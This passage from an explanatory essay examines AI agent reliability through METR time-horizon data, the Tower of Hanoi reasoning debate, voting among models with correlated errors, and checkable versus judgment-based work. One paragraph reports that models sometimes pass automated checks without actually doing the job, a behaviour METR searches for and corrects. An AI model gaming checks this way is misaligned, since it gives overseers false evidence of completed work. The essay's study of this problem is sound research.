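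The 80% horizons are much shorter. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet below come from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, and those for the other two models from a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |

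According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that models complete half the time, had been doubling every 207 days. The 80% horizon had been doubling every 204 days. By this measure, dependable performance was improving as fast as occasional success, but scores for consistency across repeated runs of the same task have barely risen.

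Ord proposed a simple explanation for the gap between the two horizons. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 50% chance becomes 25%. The model implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If the horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

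Ord no longer holds that the failure rate is constant. Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that, for every model, the failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on. Ord writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents therefore do worse on short tasks than the half-life predicts, and better on long ones. He adds that two curves fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

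Zhao shows that these data don't establish even a falling failure rate. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for each hour of a hard one. It succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would succeed on only 36% of two-hour tasks (60% squared), so the failure rate appears to fall with time even though it is constant within each task.

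METR's results for GPT-5 show this kind of mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

Models' time horizons have since become too long for the tests to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set it introduced that January (METR, 2026). By May, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

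In November 2026 METR published results on a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is now doubling every 3.6 months. If its 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, GPT-6 Astra completes tasks of roughly seven to ten hours four times out of five.

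The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

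This record refutes the claim that compounding errors make long tasks hopeless, but it is much weaker evidence about whether models can reach the reliability that many businesses need. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The Tower of Hanoi results that Marcus cited come from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The other three involved swapping two groups of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who could be together.

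Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, although their output limit allowed more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

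The number of moves a puzzle required did not predict failure well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them.

Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, objected that the puzzles were trick questions that researchers can enlarge until models run out of output tokens. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten, a solution for 13 discs needs some 82,000, so no model could have given one. But a solution for eight discs needs only about 2,600, so the limit doesn't explain why Claude's accuracy collapsed at that size, unless Claude used up its tokens on reasoning or avoided writing out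 such a long list.

Alex Lawsen raised a more damaging objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a partly joking reply written with Claude Opus. Apple's test marked models wrong for not solving the river puzzle with six or more pairs, which is impossible with the three-person boat it used. Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the moves for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, and they did well in a few trials. This shows that they knew the method, but the program is much shorter than the list of 32,767 moves it prints.

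*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated two of the puzzles. When given only solvable river puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. They still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through the moves a few at a time. The earlier river failures were therefore largely due to an error in the test, but the Tower of Hanoi result held for the models of that time.

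Sinha and colleagues accept that result but interpret it differently. The models followed the right plan for many moves before making a mistake, which suggests that they found the plan but failed to carry it out. This would also explain why giving them the method didn't help. The explanation makes no difference to someone who needs all 255 moves, but it does affect how to fix the problem.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tried to fix errors in execution. Their system used the small model GPT-4.1-mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request gave the model the method and the current position, and the model had to reply with one move. The system repeated the request until one move was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because those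 were more likely to be wrong.

If a single reply is wrong 0.2% of the time, the chance of a million correct replies in a row is practically zero. If voting continues until one move leads by three votes, the chance that a wrong move wins is at most (0.002/0.998)³, or about eight in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of even one wrong move is then below 1%. This works only if someone can divide the task into small steps in advance and if repeated replies don't share the same mistake.

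### Voting among models that share errors

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts by using several and taking a vote. If three independent models, or three independent attempts by one model, are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%.

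If the models share half their errors, the vote helps much less. All three then fail together on 5% of questions. On the other 95%, each fails independently about 5.3% of the time, and at least two fail about 0.8% of the time, so the majority is right on 94.2% of all questions. Five models raise this to 94.9%, but adding more can never raise it above 95%.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that students had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, partly because some cases are hard for everyone.

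Language models share errors too. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks from three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. The more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

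Shared mistakes make it harder to get reliable results by having good models check each other, because a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it. However, some of these apparent mistakes may be right answers, because good models that agree on the right answer are all marked wrong when the answer key is faulty.

Copies of one model are an even worse choice. Pan and colleagues describe recent experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so engineers can't calculate such a team's error rate by multiplying the error rates of its members. If a writer and a reviewer each miss 10% of errors, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. Pan and colleagues also cite a result that a chain of agents passing work along can do no better than one ideal decision-maker with all the information the agents started with,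 unless new information enters from outside.

Voting also helped little in the running-total task, where Sinha and colleagues found that taking the majority of several answers extended the length only marginally. Voting helped much more in the Tower of Hanoi because the system voted on every move and could stop an error before the next move built on it.

### Work that a machine can check

A program that tests answers is often a better safeguard than another model, because it doesn't make a language model's mistakes. If the program never accepts a wrong answer, even a model that usually fails can keep trying until an answer passes, and if it gives up, the user knows it has failed.

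Mathematics has the strictest checkers, programs called proof assistants that accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

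The compounding argument doesn't apply here, however many mistakes the agents made. The proof assistant rejects a faulty step and an agent tries again, so the error doesn't carry over into the finished proof. People have to trust only the proof assistant and the formal statement of the theorem, which in Fermat's case is short enough to read in a minute. Andrew Wiles lacked this protection when he announced a proof in 1993. Reviewers found a gap, which took him and Richard Taylor about a year to close.

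Most checkers are weaker. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 10% of a model's attempts are right, about 92% of the accepted answers will be right. If the task is so hard that only one attempt in 1,000 is right, the figure falls to about 9%, because there are far more wrong answers that could slip through. A checker that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones, and making more attempts doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are right.

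Models may also find ways to pass a check without doing the job. METR looks for such cases in its own tests, using automatic searches and human reviewers, and changes the scores when it finds them. It has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program scores it. Code that passes every test can still need changes before a colleague would accept it.

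### Work that needs judgment

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A plausible reason for such a gap is that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can check for success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can do this.

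Good evidence shows a gap between how well models do on easily checked tasks and how well they do on other tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November results. In one of the new tests, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

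The research group Epoch AI found the same when it tried six models on real tasks from its own work. According to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees. But models keep improving on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because most of these results come from a single date. The best evidence against a growing gap is that models have also improved at open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that on METR's evaluation-design tasks, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has also found exponential growth in time horizons in several fields besides software, though from very different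 starting points. The gap could still be widening if models have improved faster at checkable work, but nobody has a common scale for comparing a longer proof with a better research plan. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The difference matters for reliability even if the gap stays the same. When a model drafts research plans, no program can reject the bad ones, and a second model may miss the same errors as the first. The remaining safeguard is an expert, who has to find the errors in work that usually looks competent.
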